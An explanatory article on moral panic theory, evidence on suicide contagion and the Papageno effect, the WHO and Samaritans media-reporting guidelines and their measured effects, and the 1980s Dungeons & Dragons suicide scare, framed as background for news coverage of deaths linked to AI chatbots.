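# Moral panic, suicide-reporting guidelines and news coverage of AI-linked deaths

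## What moral panic and suicide contagion mean

Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom or Ireland. Elsewhere, a national crisis line or the local emergency number can help.

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm about a supposed threat to society that exceeds what the evidence supports. Suicide contagion, also called the Werther effect, is a rise in suicides after exposure to another suicide, for instance through the news. Researchers have studied both since the early 1970s, largely in separate literatures. Both ideas are relevant to a kind of story that has become common since 2023, in which a person dies by suicide or has a psychiatric crisis after long conversations with an AI chatbot, and relatives, lawyers or reporters say the chatbot played a part. Research on moral panics gives reasons to doubt such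 stories, and research on contagion gives reasons to worry about how journalists write them, but neither settles whether the chatbots are dangerous. A further question is whether coverage of a death can be wrong about its cause and harmful to readers while still warning of a real danger.

### Cohen's account of moral panic

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (1972) used a series of seaside disturbances as a case study of how alarm develops. The press blamed the disturbances on rival youth groups called Mods and Rockers. They began in Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England, on the cold, wet Easter weekend of 1964, and continued over the next two years. In Clacton, bored groups of young people scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol in the air. On the Monday, every national newspaper except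 *The Times* ran the disturbance as a leading story. The *Daily Telegraph* used the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups".

His definition describes a sequence, which Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides into six steps:

1. A condition, an event or a group emerges as a threat to society's values. In this case it was groups of teenagers at the seaside.
2. The mass media present the threat in a stereotyped form. Cohen found exaggeration, predictions of worse to come, and symbolisation, by which the bare word "Mod" came to signify danger.
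3. Editors, bishops, politicians and other respectable people take a moral stand. Newspapers reported calls for the Home Secretary to act, usually without saying who was calling.
4. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. Reporters had already supplied some of their own, such as that the crowds were "drunk with notoriety".
5. The authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Parliament toughened a drugs law already on its way and brought in another on criminal damage.
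6. The condition disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse. By the early 1970s hardly anyone spoke of Mods and Rockers except as a memory.

The sequence can stop at any point, and it needs people to push it along. Cohen called them moral entrepreneurs, a term he borrowed from the sociologist Howard Becker for people or groups that campaign to have something recognised and treated as a threat.

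Much of the distortion that Cohen documented contained a true fact. Newspapers reported that a boy fined £75 by magistrates in Margate had offered to pay by cheque, and the story was taken as proof that the hooligans were too rich for fines to affect them. The boy had made the offer, but three days later he admitted that he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque. A magistrate still repeated the story to Cohen four years afterwards. When one boat overturned, reports used the plural "boats". A few days after Clacton, an assistant editor of the *Daily Mirror* conceded in conversation that the affair had been "a little over-reported".

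Cohen compared the first sequence with a second, taken from research on floods and earthquakes: warning, impact, inventory (when people form a picture of what has happened) and reaction. The comparison interested him partly because newspaper coverage does not change the course of a flood, whereas he thought that publicity and punishment could produce more of the condemned behaviour, so that each reaction contributed to the next disturbance. But he later called this link from panic to further deviance the weakest in the book, complaining in his introduction to the third edition, in 2002, that it relied on loose notions of triggering, suggestibility and contagion.

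In the same introduction, Cohen wrote that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, compared with either more reliable evidence about it or other, more serious problems. He wrote that the term does not imply that nothing happened, which is a common misreading.

### Five tests, and the trouble with one of them

Cohen described how a moral panic unfolds. In *Moral Panics*, first published in 1994, the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda (2009) set out five criteria for deciding whether a scare qualifies as one. One American episode illustrates all five. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy, Adam Walsh, in Florida in 1981, his parents and others built a national campaign about missing children.

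| Test | What it requires | The missing-children campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | A heightened level of worry about some group's behaviour, visible in polls, coverage or lobbying | Polls in the mid-1980s found widespread worry about child safety |
| Hostility | An enemy whose behaviour seems to threaten society | The enemy was the psychopathic stranger |
| Consensus | At least some agreement, across society or a segment of it, that the threat is real and serious | Two federal laws followed, in 1982 and 1984 |
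| Disproportionality | More concern than the objective harm would justify | Campaigners said that 1.5 million children went missing or were abducted each year |
| Volatility | A sudden start and a quick decline | Attention fell from 1985, as journalists attacked the inflated claims |

An episode can meet all of these conditions even if the death at its centre was a real murder. Goode and Ben-Yehuda state that alarm about a genuine threat can still be excessive. Their example is methamphetamine, a harmful drug about which they think the American media also made inflated claims, such as "instant addiction".

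The concept of moral panic depends mainly on disproportionality, which also draws most of the criticism. Judging a reaction too large requires measuring both the reaction and the harm, then comparing them on one scale. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici*, a review of the concept's critics, concludes that science cannot judge due proportion at all. Cohen argued that it often can, with very simple methods. For example, if about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, a newspaper that says bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country is wrong under any theory of representation. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* supports Cohen's position and treats exaggeration as something researchers can examine empirically.

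Cohen's reply seems right where someone has counted the harm. It helps much less in the first years of a new product, when good counts may not exist, and it is no guide to how heavily the death of one child should weigh in public debate. Cohen admitted that no statistic captures the emotional and symbolic side of such events.

In 1995 an 18-year-old, Leah Betts, died after taking ecstasy, and the British press told parents that their child could be next. Her parents became public authorities on drugs for years, and anyone who disagreed with them risked looking callous. In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) argues that the five tests for a moral panic leave out the moral soul-searching involved and people's tendency to treat the event as a symptom of something wider, such as when they take a drug death as evidence that something is wrong with middle England or the family.

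Garland warns that journalists and politicians have learned to use the term to dismiss a problem, and that they can do so without checking any of the tests for a moral panic. Cohen would have disliked that use. Near the end of his later introduction, he argued that sociologists should expose both hysteria and under-reaction, in which people deny or explain away real suffering.

### Why research on new technology arrives late

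Many moral panics have concerned things that children read, watched or played. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared them to alcoholics. Her study followed a rapid growth in radio ownership, from 1.5 million sets in the United States in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. The worry about radio dramas has since vanished.

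The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with Preston and argues that technology panics repeat the same four stages. A technology spreads among young people, and the public links it to a trend that already worries them, such as delinquency or depression. Politicians then take up the worry, which is an easy way to get headlines, and leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because their field has no general theory that would let them apply what earlier researchers learned about radio or comics. Before they have usable results, a newer technology appears, the public moves on, and the cycle restarts, hence the comparison to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth rolls a boulder up a hill forever.

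Orben mainly blames the delay on that missing theory. Without it, researchers start again with each new technology and work through much the same questions. The first are broad ones, such as whether television makes children violent, which treat the technology as one thing and its users as one audience. The answers are usually unclear because children and programmes vary. Later studies separate age groups, kinds of content and reasons for use, and eventually ask whether children's existing troubles lead them to the technology, as well as whether it causes those troubles. Each refinement takes years. Meanwhile, people form habits and companies build products around the technology, until changing it is slow and expensive. Governments that want to act in time therefore have to guess, because waiting for good evidence tends to make them too late.

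In practice, governments have often made policy by guesswork. A US task force named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found that television did not raise aggression. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's 1954 book against comics helped bring in legal restrictions meant to reduce adolescent aggression, but the aggression remained a problem. Orben would prefer governments to decide early, on advice from experts who do not yet agree, and then monitor and correct their decisions.

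Orben's cycle is sometimes taken as a reason to relax about the current worry. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some present concerns about AI may fade with familiarity, as earlier worries about portable cameras did. That may well be right, and *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) offers one reason, which is that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. But if alarm greets nearly every new technology, it is poor evidence of whether a particular one is harmful or safe. The usual examples are also scares that now look quaint, which makes past alarm seem less accurate than it was. Orben expects a seriously harmful technology to come along sooner or later, and wants better research so that somebody notices in time.

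### Contagion and the Papageno effect

Cohen came to doubt that newspapers had created more Mods and Rockers, but the evidence that reports of suicide can lead to further suicides is a good deal stronger. It began with *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*, a 1974 study by the sociologist David Phillips, which compared newspaper stories about suicides with the number of suicides in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 1968. Suicides rose immediately after a publicised story. The rise was larger when the story received more publicity, and it occurred mainly in the area where the story had appeared. These last two patterns make coincidence less likely, because the effects of a bad winter or a recession would not be expected to follow a newspaper's circulation. Phillips called this the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose fictional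 suicide some readers were said to have imitated.

Later researchers narrowed the claim. Hittner re-analysed the data from two classic articles with a different statistical method and found only partial support for a Werther effect. Other work found a rise after the suicides of celebrities but not after prominent suicides in general. Sisask and Värnik reviewed 56 articles in 2012 and found that most supported a link between media reporting and suicidal behaviour, though with a risk of reporting bias. The evidence has since grown stronger, especially for celebrity suicides. The risk may be greater for a vulnerable person who identifies with the one who died, whether through admiration or a shared age, sex or circumstances.

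Almost all of this evidence is about populations. It can show that more people died in the weeks after a story than expected, but not which of them had read it or whether any one of them would otherwise have lived. It is therefore hard to blame a particular article for a particular death, for much the same reason that it is hard to blame a chatbot.

Coverage may also protect people. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues analysed 497 media items to test whether some kinds of content are associated with a rise in suicides and others with a fall. They called the fall the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is close to suicide until three boys remind him of another way out. The term now covers a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after stories of people who came through a crisis. Researchers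 have studied this effect less than the Werther effect, and an association does not show how much of the fall the stories caused. It does suggest that coverage of suicide is not harmful in itself. In *Is the narrative the message?*, Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues focus instead on the meaning a journalist gives to the event. This may be why people who work in prevention worry about accounts that present death as the natural result of one trigger.

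Some suicide-prevention organizations now avoid the word "contagion". Canada's 988 helpline prefers "suicide exposure effects" because talk of contagion can add to stigma. The metaphor also misplaces the danger by making people who have attempted suicide, or lost someone to it, sound infectious. According to 988, widely shared, excessive detail about a death can produce these effects, but open conversation about suicide does not. Most research papers still use "contagion".

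### Three questions in one story

A news report about a death and a technology usually combines several claims, including that the event happened. Records can often settle whether it did, and sometimes they show that it did not. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, for example, conclude from the evidence that the satanic ritual abuse of children in day-care centres, which caused alarm in several countries, did not take place. Garland noted in 2008 that people were still in prison because of the British version of that scare.

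Whether the technology caused the event is a separate question, and a false cause is much easier to believe when the event is real. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool killed a two-year-old, James Bulger. The trial judge said he suspected violent videos might be part of the explanation. Newspapers soon named *Child's Play 3*, supposedly the last film that one boy's father had rented. *The Sun* publicly burned horror videos, and Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies of the film. Four months later a senior police inspector said that checks of the families' homes and rental records had found neither that film nor anything like it. Even if the boys had watched it, judging whether it played a part would have required asking how many other children had watched it and harmed nobody, and how often such killings happen anyway. That last figure is the base rate, the frequency of an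 event in a population before considering a suspected cause.

A news report about a suicide can do harm even if it is accurate. Rebecca Ruiz, who reports on mental health, wrote in the magazine Undark in 2022 that journalists learn to dramatise a life through evocative detail, and that suicide prevention experts ask them not to do this when they cover suicide. She said a feature she wrote in 2013 had done the same. The details in such a piece may all be true, which may make it easier for a reader at risk to recognise himself in it.

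Any combination of answers is possible. A newspaper article could blame a chatbot for a death that had other causes, include details that put some readers at risk, and describe a fault in the product that endangers other users. The fault would remain even if the newspaper corrected its claim about the cause of that death.

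## What suicide-reporting guidelines say and whether they work

Suicide-prevention organisations write guidelines to help journalists report a death without putting other people at risk. The World Health Organization (WHO) produces the main international set, *Preventing suicide* (2023), with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The first edition appeared in 2000, and the 2023 edition is the fourth. Many countries also have their own guidelines. Samaritans, the charity that runs the 116 123 helpline, publishes *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) for newsrooms in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

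WHO lists six things to do and eight to avoid:

- Do give accurate information about where to find help.
- Do give the public accurate facts about suicide and its prevention.
- Do report stories of people who coped with hardship or suicidal thoughts.
- Do take particular care with the suicides of celebrities.
- Do take care when interviewing bereaved people or people who have been suicidal themselves.
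- Do recognise that covering suicide can affect journalists too.
- Don't make suicide the top story or repeat such stories unduly.
- Don't describe the method.
- Don't name the place or give details about it.
- Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution to problems.
- Don't reduce a suicide to a single factor.
- Don't use sensational language in headlines.
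- Don't use photographs, video, audio or social media links.
- Don't report the details of a suicide note.

### The reasons for the main rules

WHO is most concerned about descriptions of the method, because a reader already at risk may copy it. Samaritans adds that naming a method can make it seem more effective than it is, and that coverage has sometimes introduced a new, highly lethal method to a population and raised the total number of deaths. Most people who attempt suicide survive and have another chance to get help, but a more lethal method makes survival less likely. If editors decide they must mention the method, WHO asks them to do so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. The rule on locations has a similar basis, since imitative deaths have followed reports that named well-known places.

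Both organisations want suicide kept off front pages and away from the top of news bulletins, because repeated, prominent coverage has the strongest link with imitation. For online coverage, Samaritans also advises newsrooms to close comment sections, avoid links to earlier suicide stories and think hard before sending a push notification. The rule on prominence probably conflicts most with ordinary news judgement, because an editor who believes a death has exposed a danger to the public will want to lead with it.

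Samaritans advises against publishing content from suicide notes "or similar messages". WHO's advice also covers final texts, emails and social media posts, even if they are already public, because a news audience differs from the people who first received them. Publishing such messages can romanticise a death, distress the family and make it easier for a reader to identify with the person who died. Someone's last exchanges with a chatbot seem to belong in the same category.

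The advice against naming a trigger is partly about accuracy. According to WHO, suicide always involves several factors that build up together, so it would be wrong to report that someone died because a relationship ended. The advice is also about safety, since a reader whose own relationship has just ended may identify with the person who died. But WHO accepts that the stated reason may have been a significant factor, so journalists can still investigate it and report that it may have contributed, as long as they do not present it as the explanation.

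The cause of a suicide is harder to report responsibly when the explanation comes from a witness or relative. Samaritans warns reporters about repeating triggers that witnesses suggest at an inquest, and notes that a coroner needs details that a wider audience does not. WHO asks reporters to check what bereaved relatives say, because acute grief and hindsight can distort memory. Samaritans also advises against implying that deaths are connected because the people were of a similar age or background, since the similarity may be coincidence. It says that references to clusters can lead to further suicides.

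Telling readers where to get help may lead someone in crisis to seek it. WHO prefers this information at the start of a story and recommends naming only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people.

### Suicides after celebrity deaths

Much of this advice is based on studies of what happened after well-publicised deaths. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies that compared suicides before and after news reports, and based its main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% on average (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, from 14 studies that typically covered about four weeks after the reports). Where reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, from 11 studies).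 That 30% rise is the best evidence for the rule against describing methods.

The 13% is an average of very different results. The rise was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities, some of them regional politicians most people would not have recognised. Three of the 14 studies concerned the same actor, Robin Williams, and keeping only one of them reduced the average to 10%. Studies that found little or no effect also seemed to be missing from the literature, which would make the average too high. Even 10% would be a large effect, since the 2009 financial crisis was followed by a rise of about 6%, though over a longer period.

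The same analysis found no detectable effect from suicide coverage in general. Each additional article multiplied the number of suicides by 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008). Most people whose deaths make the news are not celebrities, so it would be a mistake to apply the 13% figure to them. But this result came from only five studies, mostly in one part of the world, and those studies grouped lurid, careful and hopeful articles together. The average effect could be near zero because some articles did harm and others helped.

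WHO describes one study that is closer to the case of an unknown teenager. Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined clusters of youth suicides in the United States between 1988 and 1996 and found that the first death in a cluster had often received more prominent, explicit and detailed newspaper coverage. This gives the guidelines some support outside celebrity cases, although a death that had already deeply upset a town might attract both more coverage and more imitation.

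Robin Williams died by suicide in August 2014, and news organisations reported the details widely. In *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (2018), Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes fitted a statistical model to monthly suicide counts in the United States from January 1999 to July 2014 and used it to forecast the next five months. The model predicted 16,849 suicides, but 18,690 occurred, an excess of 1,841.

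The usual figure for this increase is 9.85%, which is the excess as a share of the deaths that occurred. The excess is 10.9% of the deaths the model forecast. Samaritans quotes the 9.85% figure but describes it as an increase over the same months of the previous year, when it was measured against the model's forecast.

Suicides by the method Williams used rose by 32%, and suicides by all other methods rose by 3%. This difference makes coincidence less likely, as does the local pattern Phillips found. As a check, Fink and colleagues forecast the same months of 2013, and the forecast matched the actual numbers well.

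The total is less certain. Monthly suicides stayed near the top of the forecast range throughout 2015, although WHO says imitation usually peaks within three days of a report and levels off after about two weeks. Suicides in the United States had been rising each year, so some of the excess may reflect a trend the model underestimated. Fink and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out another cause.

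### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

An argument about a television drama showed how much depends on the forecast of expected suicides. Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenage girl who dies by suicide, on 31 March 2017. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, by Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, compared monthly suicides in the United States before and after the release, using data from 2013 to 2017. Social Work Today reported that rates among people aged 10 to 17 were higher than expected in April, June and December 2017. The researchers estimated 195 additional deaths between April and December.

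The communication researcher Daniel Romer doubted this result for two reasons. The increase was among boys, but he expected girls to identify more with the central character, who is a girl. Suicide among boys had also risen strongly from 2016 to 2017, so a forecast that didn't fully account for this trend would be too low. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), Romer adjusted for the national trend and the similarity between neighbouring months. The rise among boys in April was then no larger than the rise in March, before anyone could watch the series, and he found no effect in later months. Suicide among girls rose slightly in April, but this could easily have been chance.

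Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys account for most suicide deaths at these ages and could well identify with a girl's distress. They also argued that advertising for the series might explain the rise in March. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that a programme's effect should follow its release, and that contagion researchers would not expect advertising to have as large an effect as the programme.

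Romer's argument seems stronger. Weekly figures for 2013 to 2018 later showed that adolescent suicides normally rise from March to April, in step with the school year. After adjusting for this seasonal rise and the longer trend, the analysis found no visible effect of the series on adolescent boys. The estimate of 195 deaths is therefore a poor basis for claims about contagion.

The series may still have done harm. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles about it, found reports of more suicidal thoughts and self-harm among vulnerable viewers, but also of less stigma and more willingness to seek help. The studies were too weak to establish cause. The evidence from online searches is also ambiguous. *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media* cites a 19% rise in suicide-related searches in the three weeks after the release, but these included searches for helpline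 numbers as well as for ways to die.

Research on fiction in general is limited. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* covers six studies that counted deaths. Only two had a risk of bias as low as moderate, and both were about this series.

The studies of Williams and of *13 Reasons Why* use the same basic design, an interrupted time series. Researchers predict how many people would have died without the event, then attribute some or all of the difference between the predicted and actual numbers to it. Anything else that happened in the same weeks may also have contributed to that difference. Monthly data make this problem worse because they cannot show whether deaths rose a few days before the event or a few days after. The evidence on celebrity suicides is stronger, mainly because it covers many deaths in several countries and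 because the increase is larger for the method that people had read about.

### Stories of survival

The evidence for the Papageno effect includes randomised trials, which contagion research mostly lacks. Researchers cannot ethically assign people at risk to read dangerous articles and see whether they die, but they can show some people a hopeful story and others something else. WHO counts eight such trials since the 2010 study that named the effect. Overall, stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. The trials are good evidence that the stories caused this reduction, but they measured thoughts rather than deaths, and most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide.

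For deaths, researchers again have to rely on time series. A well-known example involves a song by the American rapper Logic, whose title was the number of the national suicide helpline. WHO reports that during the 34 days when the song received most attention, the helpline took over 9,000 more calls than expected (6.9%) and there were 245 fewer suicides (5.5%). The extra calls make the result more believable because they suggest how the song could have helped.

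In September 2024 the singer Jon Bon Jovi helped persuade a woman in Tennessee not to end her life, and the story received wide coverage. Sangsoo Shin of the University of Melbourne and colleagues compared suicides in Tennessee that month with the number expected from earlier years, in a study published online in June 2026. The psychiatrist Gratzer, who summarised the study in his newsletter, reports 106 deaths, 22% fewer than the expected 136. The fall was 26% among men, with no decrease among women.

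The researchers tested whether the fall could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for 116 earlier months, as if the rescue had happened in each. None showed as large a fall in Tennessee. They also looked at men, women and the whole population in 20 states. With 60 sets of figures, at least one is quite likely to produce its lowest result in September 2024 by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall among Tennessee men was still statistically significant, but the fall for the state as a whole was not. Gratzer's summary overstates the strength of the statewide result.

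The result for men is also hard to interpret, because the person in crisis was a woman. The researchers suggest that men responded to Bon Jovi as the rescuer, since reports did not name her. That may be true, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and they had reason to expect an effect on women. Bridge and colleagues had a similar problem when they found an effect in boys after a story about a girl. If identification with someone in the story can explain an effect on either sex, it is weak support for both findings. The monthly total also includes the ten days before the rescue, which happened on 11 September.

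Samaritans warns that even a story of survival and recovery can lead to imitation if it mentions a method or a location.

### Whether guidelines change reporting or save lives

Even if some coverage causes suicides, guidelines prevent them only if they change what newspapers print. The classic example is from Vienna, where suicides on the underground railway increased sharply from 1984 to mid-1987 and newspapers covered them dramatically. A working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and held discussions with the media, which agreed to stop reporting such cases. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994), in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*, reported that these suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed lower for five years. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, give a fall of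 more than 80% because they counted attempts as well as deaths.

The timing is striking, and five years of low numbers make it unlikely that a bad period had simply ended. But this was one city, without a comparison group, and it is unclear how far the benefit reached beyond the underground. WHO links the guidelines to a 20% fall in Vienna's overall suicide rate. Sonneck more cautiously concluded in *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)* that any influence of media reports was substantial only for particular methods. Suicides in Austria as a whole began a long decline in the same year, and other causes may have contributed.

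Vienna is also a better test of not reporting suicides than of most of the rules on WHO's list, because the newspapers largely stopped covering these deaths. That is a much bigger change than leaving out a detail or adding a helpline number. A newspaper that believes a product is dangerous is unlikely to stop covering deaths linked to it.

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of guidelines in general. It combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after guidelines came out. Fourteen looked at the quality of reporting. In this table, a ratio above 1 means a larger share of articles followed the advice afterwards. A ratio of 1.33 would mean, for example, that compliance rose from 30% of articles to 40%.

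| Advice | Studies | Ratio after guidelines (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Don't reduce a suicide to a single factor | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Report stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
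| Avoid sensational headlines | 12 | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.13) |
| Don't make suicide the top story or repeat it unduly | 6 | 0.98 (0.78 to 1.12) |
| Don't report the details of a note | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |

Only the first three rows show a clear improvement, and the third is the least certain because small studies with favourable results may have inflated it. Information about help may have improved a lot, but the studies' results varied too much to tell. Prominence and the use of notes did not improve. To follow those two rules, editors must give up some of the most newsworthy parts of a story, which may be why the rules had so little effect.

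Some of the improvements may have had causes other than the guidelines. One South Korean study compared articles from early 2004 with articles from 2013, and journalism changed in many other ways in between. Whether an article oversimplifies a death is also partly a matter of opinion, and none of the studies used the standard scoring systems for judging this.

Only three studies counted suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their combined ratio is 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.11, which is compatible with a 16% fall in suicides, an 11% rise or no change. The Austrian study found the largest benefit, an estimated 81 fewer suicides a year nationwide, mostly where cooperating newspapers had the most readers. Scotti Requena and colleagues, some of whom wrote studies in the review, conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm and may help. That is reasonable for advice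 that takes little effort to follow and removes dangerous details, but the data on deaths don't establish it.

Journalists often ignore the advice, which makes a weak average result less surprising. Guidelines are usually voluntary, although some journalism bodies include them in their codes of practice. Samaritans describes its own as advisory and says it has no wish to limit press freedom. In Israel, only about 49% of articles followed recommended practice, and most attributed the suicide to a single factor, according to an earlier study cited in *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues, 2025). Special training for journalists brought small improvements on only some of the rules.

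Measuring compliance is slow, which may be one reason compliance figures are scarce. Elyoseph and colleagues tested whether AI could do it, using 40 articles from Israel's two most widely read newspapers. ChatGPT-4's assessments closely matched those of two human readers, and Claude Opus's matched slightly less closely. The test left out photographs, which the guidelines also cover.

Some journalists reject the guidelines because they find the evidence for contagion unconvincing. In Canada, opposition from parts of the media may have limited the guidelines' effect. Scotti Requena and colleagues think results are better where journalists help write the advice and keep in contact with the people promoting it, as in Australia, where reporting of celebrity suicides improved more than it did elsewhere.

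## Dungeons and Dragons and heavy metal: suicide scares of the 1980s

In the 1980s, campaigners and bereaved parents in the United States blamed some young people's suicides on the game Dungeons & Dragons and on heavy metal records. The WHO had not yet issued guidelines for reporting suicide, and some of the coverage attributed these deaths to a single cause. The game's defenders answered mainly with statistics. The dispute over the records went to court, where judges decided most of it on legal grounds.

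### The missing student

Dungeons & Dragons, first published in 1974, is a game of make-believe with rules. Each player invents a character, such as a thief or a wizard, while one person describes the imaginary world and dice rolls decide the fights. Few people had heard of the game until the case of James Dallas Egbert, a 16-year-old prodigy at Michigan State University, made it famous. Egbert disappeared from his dormitory in August 1979. William Dear, a private investigator on the case, knew little about the game but suggested that Egbert might have gone into the university's steam tunnels to act out a live version of it.

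Egbert turned up alive a month later. He had been under intense academic pressure and addicted to drugs, and he had reportedly attempted suicide twice while missing. He died by suicide in August 1980. In 1984 Dear published a book arguing that the news media had misrepresented what happened, but by then the tunnel story had inspired a novel, *Mazes and Monsters*, and a television film with Tom Hanks. In January 1985 the newspaper article *Fantasy Game Turns Into Deadly Reality* still described Dear as the man who had tracked down a student playing the game in the tunnels.

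### Patricia Pulling's campaign

Patricia Pulling's teenage son, who played Dungeons & Dragons at his high school in Virginia, died by suicide in June 1982. She came to believe that a curse placed on his character during a game hours earlier had driven him to it. She sued the school's principal, but a court dismissed the suit in October 1983. Pulling then became a moral entrepreneur in Becker's sense. She founded Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons (BADD), lectured to police officers, appeared on national television and worked as an expert on the game in murder trials in three states.

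Much of the detail about Pulling's methods comes from an opponent, Stackpole (1990), who earned his living as a game designer and attacked her campaign in *The Pulling Report*. But he compared her material with the originals, and some of what he found is damaging. When Pulling reprinted a *Washington Post* story about her son, she used only the first 14 of its 20 column inches, which left out a classmate's remark that her son had many problems unconnected with the game. She also rearranged an Arizona newspaper's story about another death so that it ended with a police chief blaming role-playing games. The original ended with the young man's mother saying she wanted answers.

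Her figures were just as careless. She estimated that 4% of teenagers and 4% of adults in the Richmond area were involved in Satanic worship, and added the two to get 8% of the population. When a reporter pointed out that the total would still be 4%, she answered that 8% was probably conservative anyway.

Stackpole also noticed that Pulling told television audiences her son's death had come without warning, but told police officers that his behaviour had been severely disturbed for weeks. He concluded that she had either missed the signs she accused the school of missing or misled the public. His conclusion seems harsh, given WHO's warning about grief and memory. Reporters could have checked her account, because Pulling's own lawyer had argued in court that the school knew the boy was in severe emotional distress.

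The CBS programme *60 Minutes* covered the controversy on 15 September 1985. According to a timeline in The Escapist, a games magazine, it treated Pulling respectfully and made Gary Gygax, the game's co-creator, sound callous and evasive. Newspaper articles could be more careful than their headlines. *Fantasy Game Turns Into Deadly Reality*, for example, reported that no scientific study had linked the game to suicide and that the evidence was largely anecdotal.

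Cardwell (1994), in *The Attacks on Role-Playing Games*, counted 111 Associated Press and United Press International stories from 1979 to 1992 that mentioned such games. The two agencies together averaged only about eight a year, although many newspapers could print each story.

### How many deaths to expect

Deaths among players mean little without the base rate, since some players would have died by suicide anyway. Stackpole (1989), in *Game Hysteria and the Truth*, estimated this number from the 4 million players given in Pulling's own book and the yearly suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 24, which had varied between 11.7 and 12.8 per 100,000 since the game came out. At those rates, between 468 and 512 suicides a year would be expected among players. Pulling had linked 125 deaths to such games by 1987, and about half of those were murders.

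Other critics made the same calculation with different figures. A reply to *60 Minutes* in Retroist's *Dungeons & Dragons Saves Lives* used the programme's numbers: 40 million teenagers, 3 million of them players, and 5,000 teenage suicides in a year, 12 of them among players. *Dungeons & Dragons and Burgers* (Kelly, 2022) describes a later version by James Zimring, a pathologist at the University of Virginia.

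| Version | Players | Suicides expected in a year | Deaths linked to the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackpole | 4 million | 468 to 512 | 125 by 1987, about half of them murders |
| Retroist | 3 million | About 375 | 12 suicides in one year |
| Kelly, on Zimring | 3 million | About 360 | 28 murders and suicides in about five years |

All of these figures are uncertain. The number of players came from Pulling's own book, so it was fair to use in an argument with her, but it is unclear how often someone had to play to be counted. Even if only a quarter of the 4 million played regularly, about 120 suicides a year would be expected among them, roughly twice the number on Pulling's whole list.

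The suicide rate is too high for the younger players because it covers people aged 15 to 24, and suicide is rarer in early adolescence. The *60 Minutes* figures probably have the same problem. They imply a rate of 12.5 per 100,000, which suggests that the 5,000 "teenage" suicides included people in their early twenties. But if most players were boys, who die by suicide more often than girls, the expected number of suicides should be higher.

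The count of deaths is the weakest figure. Pulling's list contained only deaths that somebody had connected with the game and that she had heard about. Nobody had checked every suicide among young Americans to see who had played. The critics were therefore comparing an incomplete list with an estimate of every death.

Some of them then drew too strong a conclusion. The reply to *60 Minutes* included a calculation that players' suicide rate was 96% lower than that of other teenagers, and Zimring said the game was "if anything, protective". A 96% reduction would be extraordinary for any treatment, and it is much more likely that the count missed some deaths.

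The calculation shows that Pulling's list was not evidence of danger, because a harmless game with millions of young players would have produced a list at least as long. But it cannot rule out that the game did some harm. If playing raised the risk of suicide by a tenth, about 50 more players would have died each year, and the increase would not have been detectable in either side's figures. The same calculation for chatbot users cannot rule out harm from chatbots either.

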